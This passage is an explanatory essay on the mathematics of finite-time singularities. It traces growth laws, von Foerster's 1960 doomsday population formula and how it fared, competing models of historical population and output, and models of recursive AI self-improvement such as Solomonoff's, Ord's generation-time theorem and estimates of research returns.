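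Since ln 1 is zero, a quantity that starts at exactly 1 would never grow under either law. Moravec avoided the problem by using 1 + ln x instead of ln x, which makes both laws fit the 2% example. Under dx/dt = 0.02x(1 + ln x), the size after t years is exp(e^(0.02t) - 1), where exp(y) means e^y. It is 5.3 in year 49, about 600 in year 100 and 2 × 10^23 in year 200, and it stays finite at every date. (Kurzweil's appendix ends with this equation, apart from the 0.02, and gives a solution that is too large by a factor of e.) Under dx/dt = 0.02x(1 + ln x)², the size is exp(t/(50 - t)), which goes to infinity in year 50, like the hyperbola.

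A table in Ord's paper lists laws in order of increasing feedback, with the growth that each produces. These are most of its rows, without constants:

| Speed f(x) | Growth x(t) | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| e^(-x) | ln t | No |
| 1/x | √t | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √x | t² | No |
| x^0.999 | t^1000 | No |
| x | e^t | No |
| x·ln x | e^(e^t) | No |
| x·ln x·ln(ln x) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| x·ln x·(ln(ln x))² | e^(e^(1/(t* - t))) | Yes |
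| x(ln x)² | e^(1/(t* - t)) | Yes |
| x^1.001 | 1/(t* - t)^1000 | Yes |
| x² | 1/(t* - t) | Yes |
| x³ | 1/√(t* - t) | Yes |
| e^x | -ln(t* - t) | Yes |

Multiplying by further logarithms gives a quadruple exponential, a quintuple exponential and so on, all without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity. Moravec had found the same pattern in 2003. With infinitely many factors, his product is infinite for every x above 1, because the nth factor is about 1 + 2/n for large n and the product of such factors grows without limit. He had guessed that it would be a function "still barely faster than linear". There is no fastest-growing law without a singularity and no slowest-growing law with one, since for any f with a finite integral one can construct a slower one whose integral is also finite.

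How much does the gap matter? Economists already call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because a power picked at random would never be exactly 1, and the gap looks narrower still. Ord replies that this reasoning assumes a power law in the first place, whereas x·ln x can arise naturally, as in his example of AI researchers who benefit from having more colleagues. He concedes that small losses from duplicated work would push a system out of the gap. (He thinks the gap becomes far wider once each step of the feedback takes time.)

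Aghion and colleagues describe another way growth could accelerate. If machines make all goods, and technology improves at a steady rate for other reasons, then part of the economy's growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. Suppose that part is 2% a year today and technology improves by 1% a year. After about 70 years that part is 4%, and after 140 years it is 8%. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, which makes output a double exponential. They call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but output stays finite on every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They classify Kurzweil's forecast as Type I, which fits his double exponentials. They classify Vinge's as Type II, which is harder to defend because no quantity in his 1993 paper becomes infinite.

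### Weaker feedback, higher curve

The feedback gets stronger as you go down the lower half of Ord's table, but surprisingly, the curve gets lower close to the blow-up date. In the 2% example, the hyperbola reaches 50 in year 49. By then exp(t/(50 - t)) has reached about 2 × 10^21, even though it grows more slowly than the hyperbola at any given size above 13.

Both quantities take 50 years to reach infinity, but the hyperbola stays small for almost all of that time. It passes a thousand with 18 days left, a million with 26 minutes left and a billion with 1.6 seconds left. With the squared logarithm, the quantity passes the same three sizes with more than six years, 3.4 years and 2.3 years left. Because its feedback is weaker, it takes years to grow from a billion to infinity, so it has to reach a billion earlier. Ord therefore describes this growth as faster than any hyperbola but less "explosive",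 since less of it happens in the final moment.

The function f = e^x is at the other extreme. Scaled to start at 1 with 2% growth, it gives the curve 1 - ln(1 - t/50), which also becomes infinite in year 50. The curve has reached only 4.9 in year 49, and one second before the singularity it is at 22. Kurzweil's appendix includes a law of this type and describes the result as slow growth that explodes close to the singularity. If we know only that a quantity becomes infinite in finite time, we therefore know very little about how large it will be at any particular moment before then.

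### An exponential that diverges on a date

People sometimes speak of exponential growth towards a singularity. The phrase is wrong for e^t, which is finite at every finite time, but it fits exp(1/(t* - t)) quite well, since that function goes to infinity as t approaches t*. It is a solution of dx/dt = x(ln x)². Under this equation, the logarithm u = ln x obeys du/dt = u², so u grows hyperbolically, as 1/(t* - t), and x = e^u = exp(1/(t* - t)).

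The quantity in the 2% example grows like an ordinary exponential running on a clock that keeps speeding up. In year t the clock shows t/(50 - t), and the quantity grows by a factor of e for each unit on it. The clock shows 1 in year 25, 4 in year 40, 49 in year 49 and 499 about five weeks before year 50. The reading and the quantity both go to infinity as year 50 approaches, whereas an ordinary exponential takes infinite time to do so.

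This curve differs from a hyperbola in kind, and mathematicians describe the difference using terms from complex analysis. *Taylor's Theorem and Classifying Isolated Singularities* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College, divides the isolated singularities of a function into three classes. A singularity is removable if the function approaches a finite value there, as (sin z)/z approaches 1 at zero. It is a pole if the function goes to infinity there, but multiplying it by some whole-number power of the distance z gives a result that approaches a finite, non-zero value. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, because z · 1/z is 1. Every other isolated singularity is essential.

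If z is the time left, t* - t, the hyperbola 1/z has a pole at z = 0. Multiplying by z cancels that pole, but no power of z keeps e^(1/z) finite as z approaches 0. For example, z^10 × e^(1/z) is about 0.000002 when z is 0.1, but about 3 × 10^23 when z is 0.01, and it keeps rising as z shrinks further. This is also why e^(1/z) eventually overtakes every hyperbola 1/z^n, however large n is.

The two formulas also differ after year 50. Just after that date the hyperbola is hugely negative, so its magnitude is large on both sides. The formula exp(t/(50 - t)) passes every limit just before year 50, but it gives 7 × 10^(-23) for year 51 and approaches zero as t falls back towards 50. If z approaches zero along the imaginary axis, the magnitude of e^(1/z) stays at exactly 1. At a pole the magnitude tends to infinity from every direction, whereas at an essential singularity the limit depends on the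 direction of approach. The series e^(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + ... also has infinitely many negative powers of z, while the series for a pole has only finitely many.

Some growth curves in Ord's table fall outside this classification. Growth under f = e^x follows a logarithm, which *Analytic and Asymptotic Methods for Nonlinear Singularity Analysis* lists as a branch point, a singularity where a function does not return to its original value after a full circle around it.

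The exponential e^t has no singularity at any finite point, real or complex, because its power series 1 + t + t²/2 + ... converges for every t. It has an essential singularity at infinity, where it grows without limit as t goes to +∞ and shrinks to zero as t goes to -∞. Replacing t by 1/(t* - t) moves that singularity to the finite time t*.

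## Have population and output ever grown that way?

World population followed something close to a hyperbola from about 1700 until at least 1960, but later departed from it. Whether population followed a hyperbola before 1700, and whether world output ever did, depends on figures for centuries with very few censuses.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people on Earth would go to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their paper, *Doomsday*, appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960 with that date in its title. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. His co-authors were two of his students.

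Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as in the logistic equation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their number N levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be an exception because they communicate. Flies play a game against each other, in which one fly's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, until in the end the whole species plays as a single side against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and has a higher standard of living, so its relative growth rate should rise with N. The authors tentatively set that rate equal to a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

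N = K/(t* - t)^k

with K another constant. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the simplest case k is 1.

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and chose the three constants that brought the curve closest to them. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

with an error of 5.5 years on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The estimates scatter around the curve by about 7%. The authors had supposed that growth would depend only weakly on numbers, but an exponent of 0.99 means that the relative growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the population. In the power law dx/dt = kx^r, that makes r about 2.01.

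On a hyperbola like this, each doubling takes half the remaining time. (The article gives the factor as 0.445, but its own formula for doubling times gives 0.50 when the exponent is 0.99.) At the start of 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doublings were due in 1993, 2010 and 2018.

The exact day was partly a joke. The decimals in 2026.87 correspond to a date between 12 and 16 November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The margin of error was five and a half years, so no single day was meaningful. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria. In an early version of the article, humanity was to "choke" to death on the day. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". By the paper's formula, the population would not reach one person per square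 metre of land until about eleven hours before the end.

Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that the date could have been predicted centuries earlier. They said Charlemagne could have forecast it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had had the formula and the evidence available at the time. They thought their own forecast was accurate to within about ten years, because it extended the record by only 4%. That percentage is measured in calendar years since the birth of Christ. Over the whole record, the fitted curve rises from 95 million people to 2.7 billion, which is fewer than five doublings, but the forecast required infinitely many more.

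The formula also fails for the very distant past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper cheerfully remarks that the assumption about communication loses some of its meaning so far back.

The milestones that Johansen and Sornette list and the World Bank's figure for mid-2023 show how the forecast fared. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) uses the World Bank figure in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. All figures are in billions.

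| Year | Estimate or count | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 54 |

### Thirty years ahead of schedule

Critics called the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, according to a second account by MacEachern, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Demographers pointed out that the doubling time can hardly drop below the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls. That is true, but it rules out little of the predicted growth, because the formula's doubling time only reaches nine months in May 2025, when it already gives 120 billion people. A stricter limit comes from the number of women of childbearing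 age, who make up roughly a quarter of all people. If every one of them had a child each year and nobody died, the population would grow by 25% a year. The formula passes that rate near the end of 2022, with 46 billion people. Biology alone therefore rules out the infinite population and the last four years before it, but not the crowding the formula predicts before then.

*"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, the authors' 1962 reply, defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. Von Foerster found it hard to tell supporters from critics. According to MacEachern, von Foerster wrote a withering answer to one letter, learned at the last moment that its author had been joking, and hurried to revise his answer before it went to print.

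The demographer Harold Dorn was wrong when he wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the later exchange in *Science*, which includes a 1975 piece called *Is Doomsday on Target?* and one from 1987 called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The second title was accurate, since there were 5 billion people in 1987 and the formula gives 4.7 billion. The population did not fall behind the curve until about 1993, halfway between the article's publication and the doomsday it predicted.

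The growth rate fell below the formula's forecast before the population did. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, against 1.7% on the formula. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7%, against 2.2%, and from 1987 to 1999 by 1.5%, against 3%. Growth had dropped below the forecast by the 1980s at the latest, but the earlier, faster growth kept the population above the forecast for years afterward. For mid-2023 the formula gives growth of 29% a year, when the actual rate was below 1%.

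The population growth rate peaked soon after the article came out. Johansen and Sornette put the maximum at 2.1% in 1970. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the peak was about 2.3% in 1963, based on more recent figures. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right at the moment it stopped being right. In *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report, he concedes that nobody in 1960 could have known this.

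Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) sums up the usual explanation for the turn. Medicine, sanitation and a better food supply cut child deaths, which raised the growth rate without parents having more babies. Once parents could expect their children to live, they had fewer of them, and contraception and the move to cities also lowered birth rates. Even without smaller families, this kind of acceleration had to end, because the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and a death rate can't fall below zero.

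Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for smaller families. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, and calculated that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, but the population is still growing, partly because the death rate has fallen too. They had expected falling death rates to make the task harder.

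Growth did not continue as before, but that alone does not make the forecast wrong, because its subtitle made it conditional on such growth. However, the article also argued "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, as it had for a hundred. It presented the tendency of larger populations to grow faster as a property of creatures that communicate. People now communicate more than ever, yet for about sixty years the growth rate has fallen as population has risen.

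Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports a similar criticism by the economist Javier Birchenall, from an October 2026 essay in *Science*. He credits the hyperbola with beating the official projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. In his view, the mistake was to treat temporary conditions as permanent. Somebody in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall ends with a projection in which the world's population shrinks at Japan's rate of 0.77% a year and reaches zero on 5 May 3108. At a steady 0.77% a year, though, about two million people would still be alive on that date, so he must have used some other curve or stopping point.

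On the day itself the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* met in Vienna, with Yakovenko as organiser. One session took place in a reception room that Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes as "reassuringly spacious". There were about 8.3 billion people in the world. The United Nations' 2024 projection has the number rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining, as Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026) reports, and more than half of all countries already have too few births to replace their populations without immigration. (Yakovenko himself expects a peak around 2030.)

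### More people, more ideas

Coalitions against nature are a rather vague reason for growth to accelerate. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact one by combining two assumptions familiar to economists.

One is that ideas are free to share. A better plough is as useful to a million farmers as to ten, so what counts is how many ideas people have in total. If everybody is equally likely to have a good one, twice as many people produce twice as many. Kremer therefore let technology A improve at a relative rate proportional to the population P. The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology did not make people richer for long, because they had more surviving children until income per head was back at subsistence. Population therefore rose and fell with technology, and its relative growth rate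 was a fixed multiple of technology's. Put together, the two assumptions make the relative growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

dP/dt = cP²

where c is a constant. This is the hyperbola with r = 2, which von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

The result holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about research. Suppose that a given number of people add a fixed amount to technology each year instead of a fixed percentage, so that progress gets relatively harder as technology advances. With land fixed and labour counting for two thirds of production, the population that can live at subsistence rises as the cube of the technology level, A. Then dP/dt is proportional to P to the power 5/3. Because this exponent is still above 1, population in the model still becomes infinite at a finite date.

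Kremer first plotted the growth rate of world population against its size over a million years and found that the rate rose roughly in proportion to population until the second half of the twentieth century. This test uses much the same ancient estimates as other researchers' curves. His second test, which is more original, compares regions that were separated when the ice sheets melted some twelve thousand years ago and the rising sea cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If people everywhere began with similar technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they had more people to come up with ideas. By 1500 there were about 4.9 people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in both Australia and Tasmania. On Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out.

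Kremer's theory predicts this order, and the comparison doesn't depend on estimates of the world's Stone Age population. But it covers only a handful of regions, and the larger ones had other advantages. Eurasia, for example, had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, which could have produced the same ranking even if larger populations didn't produce more ideas.

Kremer also built the end of the acceleration into his model. At low incomes, people have more children as they get richer, but above some level they have fewer. From then on, population no longer rises with technology, and its hyperbolic growth ends. Unlike the coalition argument, his theory explains why the growth rate could rise for so long and then fall. New ideas can still raise output after they stop raising population, so the question shifts from population to output.

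### 2052 and 2047

Forty years after the doomsday article, Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to United Nations estimates for the years 0 to 1998 and moved the date to 2052, plus or minus ten years. They acknowledged that many curves with different dates fit the data almost equally well, so they first fixed the date by hand and let the exponent adjust. The exponent came out as 0.88 with the date set at 2030, 1.01 at 2040 and 1.14 at 2050.

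The relative growth rate on such a curve is the exponent divided by the number of years left. For 1960 that gives 0.88/70, 1.01/80 and 1.14/90, which are all about 1.3% a year. In the middle of the twentieth century, the higher exponents almost exactly offset the later dates. By 2020 the rates are 8.8%, 5.1% and 3.8% a year, all far above the actual rate.

When Johansen and Sornette fitted a simple curve without fixing the date in advance, they got 2078, with an exponent of 1.9. The 2052 date comes from a more elaborate formula that adds oscillations to the curve. To test that date, they refitted the formula to eight versions of the data, made by dropping a few points from one end or adding one. Seven versions roughly agreed. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, did not, and the ten-year margin excludes it. That version was the closest to a real forecast because it used only data from before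 the slowdown.

Their claim that the economy has the same blow-up date is weaker than it sounds. For world output, they tried only 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three dates fitted satisfactorily. The matching date, 2053, comes from two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, which measures the price of some large American companies. They fitted the logarithm of both output and the index, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. The curve for output is therefore the exponential of a hyperbola, similar to exp(1/(t* - t)), which is a much more extreme forecast than the one for population.

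Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They argued that friction and finite size always smooth out singularities in nature, and that a slowdown beginning 80 years, or 4% of the period studied, before the predicted date showed that the transition had started. That may be so, but if both faster and slower growth support the theory, the decades since 1970 can't count as a test of it.

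David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a more careful model of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, random shocks occur at every moment and each one affects all later output, just as a plague that halves the population leaves fewer people to have children for generations afterwards. Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated the distance of each point from it as an independent error. When Roodman's model is fitted to estimates of output back to 10,000 BCE, the relative growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the world economy raises the growth rate by about 46%. A blow-up is all but certain in this model, and half of the simulated futures reach it by 2047.

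Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves something out, such as natural resources, and as a reason not to assume that growth will stay as steady as it has been lately. The date also looks too early on his own figures. If we ignore chance, the blow-up formula from the previous section, t* = 1/((r - 1)g), with r - 1 = 0.55 and 28 years to go from 2019, requires a growth rate of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy was growing about half as fast, and with 3% growth the same formula gives a date around 2080.

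Output stopped accelerating at about the same time as population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, and by 3% a year over the next quarter of a century. Roodman acknowledges that recent growth has been slower than his model predicts. The model allows for enough random variation to accommodate a fifty-year slowdown in a series that covers twelve thousand years. But if the curve is supposed to be nearing its blow-up date, the last fifty years should contain a large share of all the doublings.

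### A ramp or a staircase?

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as three eras, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than as a hyperbola. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. He suggested that if the pattern continued, a fourth era might double the economy in weeks or even days. Because growth within each era is exponential, none of them has a date at which output would become infinite.

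Hanson used the same estimates of world output, by the economist Brad DeLong, as Johansen and Sornette, who believed in a singularity. He had passed the figures on to them. Both curves can fit these data because in each of Hanson's eras the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next era began, and growth in the next era was between 60 and 280 times faster. On a hyperbola with r = 2, an economy that has grown by a factor of a few hundred is also growing a few hundred times faster, so Hanson's series of eras follows the same overall path. To tell the two curves apart, one would need to know whether growth sped up within the farming era, between about 8000 BCE and 1700.

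Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, doubted that anyone knows. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) he argued that population figures for most of that era are little better than guesses. Without them, the case for one long acceleration rests on the last few centuries, when the Industrial Revolution explains the speed-up without any law of history. Estimates of ancient output don't provide an independent check, because researchers calculate them by multiplying population by an assumed income per person. Johansen and Sornette mention in passing that population statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression. If so, part of the smoothness that impressed von Foerster and colleagues came from how the estimates were made, and the 7% scatter measures agreement among the estimates rather than their accuracy.

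How much this matters can be worked out from the milestones in the table above, adding that the population reached 600 million in about 1600. On a hyperbola with r = 2, the relative growth rate divided by the population never changes. Here it is in percent a year for each billion people alive (strictly, the fall in 1/N over the period divided by the number of years):

| Period | Growth rate per billion people |
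|---|---|
| 0 to 1600 | 0.10 |
| 1600 to 1804 | 0.33 |
| 1804 to 1927 | 0.41 |
| 1927 to 1960 | 0.51 |
| 1960 to 1974 | 0.60 |
| 1974 to 1987 | 0.38 |
| 1987 to 1999 | 0.28 |
| 1999 to 2023 | 0.18 |

From 1600 to 1974 the figure stays within a factor of two while the population grows almost sevenfold, so a hyperbola describes that period fairly well. Before 1600 the feedback was several times weaker, but this conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimate of 300 million people in the year 0. With the 100 million that the doomsday formula gives, the first row becomes 0.52, and a single hyperbola would fit the whole record up to 1974. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) uses about 200 million for the period of the Roman Empire, which gives 0.21. Present estimates therefore count against a single hyperbola for the past two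 thousand years, though Garfinkel distrusts estimates of this kind.

Yakovenko reaches the same conclusion with a longer series. He finds that the population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then rose slowly above the exponential, in line with dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. The first term is ordinary exponential growth and the second is the hyperbola's feedback, which matters more as numbers rise. This curve also blows up, but not until the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and from then until about 2000 the population followed a hyperbola that blows up in 2030.

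If Yakovenko is right, Elizabeth I could not have forecast doomsday to within 110 years, because the trend of her own time would have led her to put it about eleven centuries too late. Birchenall's observer in 200 BCE, by contrast, expected far too many people far too soon. A date that moves by a thousand years when the trend changes is unlikely to have been built into human history from the start.

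Other recent analyses give different but overlapping dates for the hyperbolic period. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, using 206 population estimates spanning twelve thousand years, find that the 1960 formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well and that a different pattern has held for the last six decades. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says that the formula fits from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Yakovenko's end date is later partly because he judges the fit by the level of the population, which stayed near the curve for decades after the growth rate had begun to fall.

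A single exponential cannot describe the last two thousand years on any of the estimates, because the growth rate rose at least twentyfold between the first row of the table and the 1960s. There is also no serious doubt that population growth has been slowing for half a century. The exponent and the date remain uncertain even where the figures are good, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. It is also unclear whether growth before 1600 accelerated smoothly or in steps. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues' version of the farming era has a jump in the growth rate after about 5500 BCE, more than five hundred years in which the population hardly grew, and a setback at the Black Death. That looks more like Hanson's steps than like a smooth feedback, but steps of that size are also well within the errors that Garfinkel describes.

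Even if researchers agreed on the shape of growth over the last three centuries, its cause would remain open. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, and shows that between 1700 and 2000 atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. He thinks population and fuel use drove each other, with fuel supporting more people and more people digging up more fuel. The linear relationship fits that explanation, but it would look the same if a third factor, such as Kremer's growing stock of ideas, had been raising both.

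## Can a feedback loop whose steps take time produce a singularity?

Yes, but only if the steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit before a fixed date. No real loop is likely to keep shortening its steps like this, because some part of the work always takes a minimum time.

The growth equations in the earlier sections assume that every gain immediately starts producing further gains. Real feedback takes time. A better chip design doesn't speed up anyone's work until a factory has made the chip. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord compares this with a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, which is short enough for a smooth curve to describe the growth well enough. The steps do matter when AI systems help to build better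 AI systems, because that loop can take months or years.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a model of this loop in 1985. In Ord's simple version, artificial researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, computer speed passes every limit before the end of year 4.

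At the end of each step the speed is exactly 4/(4 - t) times its starting value, which is a hyperbola. Growth in steps can therefore have a singularity. (Solomonoff's full model has more parts. According to Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, it describes a community of human and artificial computer scientists whose size depends on spending and on computing power per dollar.)

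Speed doesn't have to double with each generation to produce a singularity. Moravec found that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first step takes two years, all the steps together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, a million generations take about 29 years, the total time grows without limit, and speed grows exponentially. The borderline between the two cases is the same chain of logarithms as in the blow-up condition for smooth growth.

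This argument depends mostly on assuming that every doubling needs the same amount of thought and that only thinking takes time. In practice, chip-makers have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up the pace, and a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think.

### Infinitely many steps

Ord separates the two things that a loop does. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth step, meaning the time the loop takes to go round for the nth time, and let Aₙ be the capability of the AI after n steps. His theorem is that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

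- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite number;
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

To prove this, suppose both conditions hold, so that the gains have no finite total but the generation times do. A passes any given level after finitely many steps, and those steps end before the total time is up because the later steps also take time. So A passes every level before a fixed date. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above a certain level, even after infinitely many steps.

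Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the nth step takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four steps, or just over two months. After the fifth, its number of digits is a 620-digit number. Yet A is finite on every date, because the step times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite total. In the other, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, so each gain is smaller than the last. The infinitely many steps take 100.6 months in total, and A goes to infinity in that time. A has gained 10 after about ten months, and 1,000 with a little over three hours left.

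If there is a shortest possible step, the first condition fails and there is no singularity, however large each gain is. The earlier hyperbola starts at 1 with 2% growth and becomes infinite in year 50. If the quantity instead receives its gains once a year, like interest, it reaches 18 in year 50, a million in year 57 and about 2 × 10^36 in year 60. In that last year it doubles 57 times. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so a forecaster who tracked only doubling times could easily and wrongly expect a singularity.

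Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found the same difference between stepwise and smooth versions of models in which new things come from combining old ones. In the simplest version, a collection of M elements gains new ones in proportion to 2^M - 1, the number of ways to combine the existing ones. Computed step by step, M is finite on every date, but the smooth version of the rule has a singularity. Fitted to two lists of milestones in cosmic and human history, smooth models of this family give blow-up dates of 2027 and 2029. The physicists warn against using them for long-term predictions, because the smooth and stepwise versions diverge as the date approaches. That is sound advice for a loop with a fixed step, but writing a model in steps does not show that the real process has them. Babies are born every day of the year, and the time that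 matters for population growth is how long they take to grow up.

Whether the generation time of AI research could shrink towards zero depends on the loop. Ord gives times ranging from decades for inventing a new way to print chips, to months for improving how a model is trained, to seconds for rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Making training faster would shorten the slower loops. Repeating this indefinitely could meet the first condition, but Ord expects the speedups to reach a limit.

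### Models that do reach infinity

Economists usually leave generation times out of their models. Aghion and colleagues distinguished growth rates that rise without bound from output that becomes infinite in finite time, and showed that the second can happen without machines doing every task. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and each new idea makes the next one moderately easier to find (φ = 1/2 in their notation). Output then becomes infinite in finite time if, with labour and machines held fixed, it rises faster than the square root of the stock of ideas. This result requires that machines can replace people fairly easily. If they can't, scarce human labour holds growth back until machines do every task.

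The published proof of this result contains a mistake. In notes on his copy of the chapter, Jones thanks the economist Phil Trammell for pointing it out and supplying a correct proof. He also links to what he calls an elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply similar mathematics to AI software. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their research equation is

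dA/dt = A^(1-β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, and

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ-β)

This is the power law from the earlier section, and it has a singularity when the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. The estimates, averaged over three branches of AI research, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives a ratio of 1.386.

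With these values, each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the starting rate takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stop there. If the doublings continued forever in the same pattern, A would reach infinity in month 19, less than two months later.

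*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio by comparing progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with the number of papers in each field. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.069 to 3.212, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields start well below 1, running from 0.727 to 2.094 and from 0.380 to 2.708. The average of 1.386 has no interval.

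The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio, so the odd value matters less than it seems to. If λ is 1 and the ratio is still 1.386, the date moves from month 19 to about month 26.

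A shortage of computing power would matter more. Ho and Whitfill got a ratio of about 0.96 when they measured research by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of papers, assuming that doubling both doubles the research. All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the returns could fall to a third of their value, which would put every estimate below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

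None of these authors expects anything to become infinite. Chan and colleagues write that "real constraints make this result impossible", since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that the returns ratio must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

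Kendiukhov treats the infinity as marking the date of a great change. In his example, computers double in power every 18 months and must become a hundred times more powerful to match human engineers, which takes ten years. They then start to improve themselves, and their power reaches infinity 2.2 years later. At the old pace, computing power would double fewer than two times in those 2.2 years. The date makes sense only if the machines can redesign and rebuild themselves almost without delay, so I don't trust it even as a marker.

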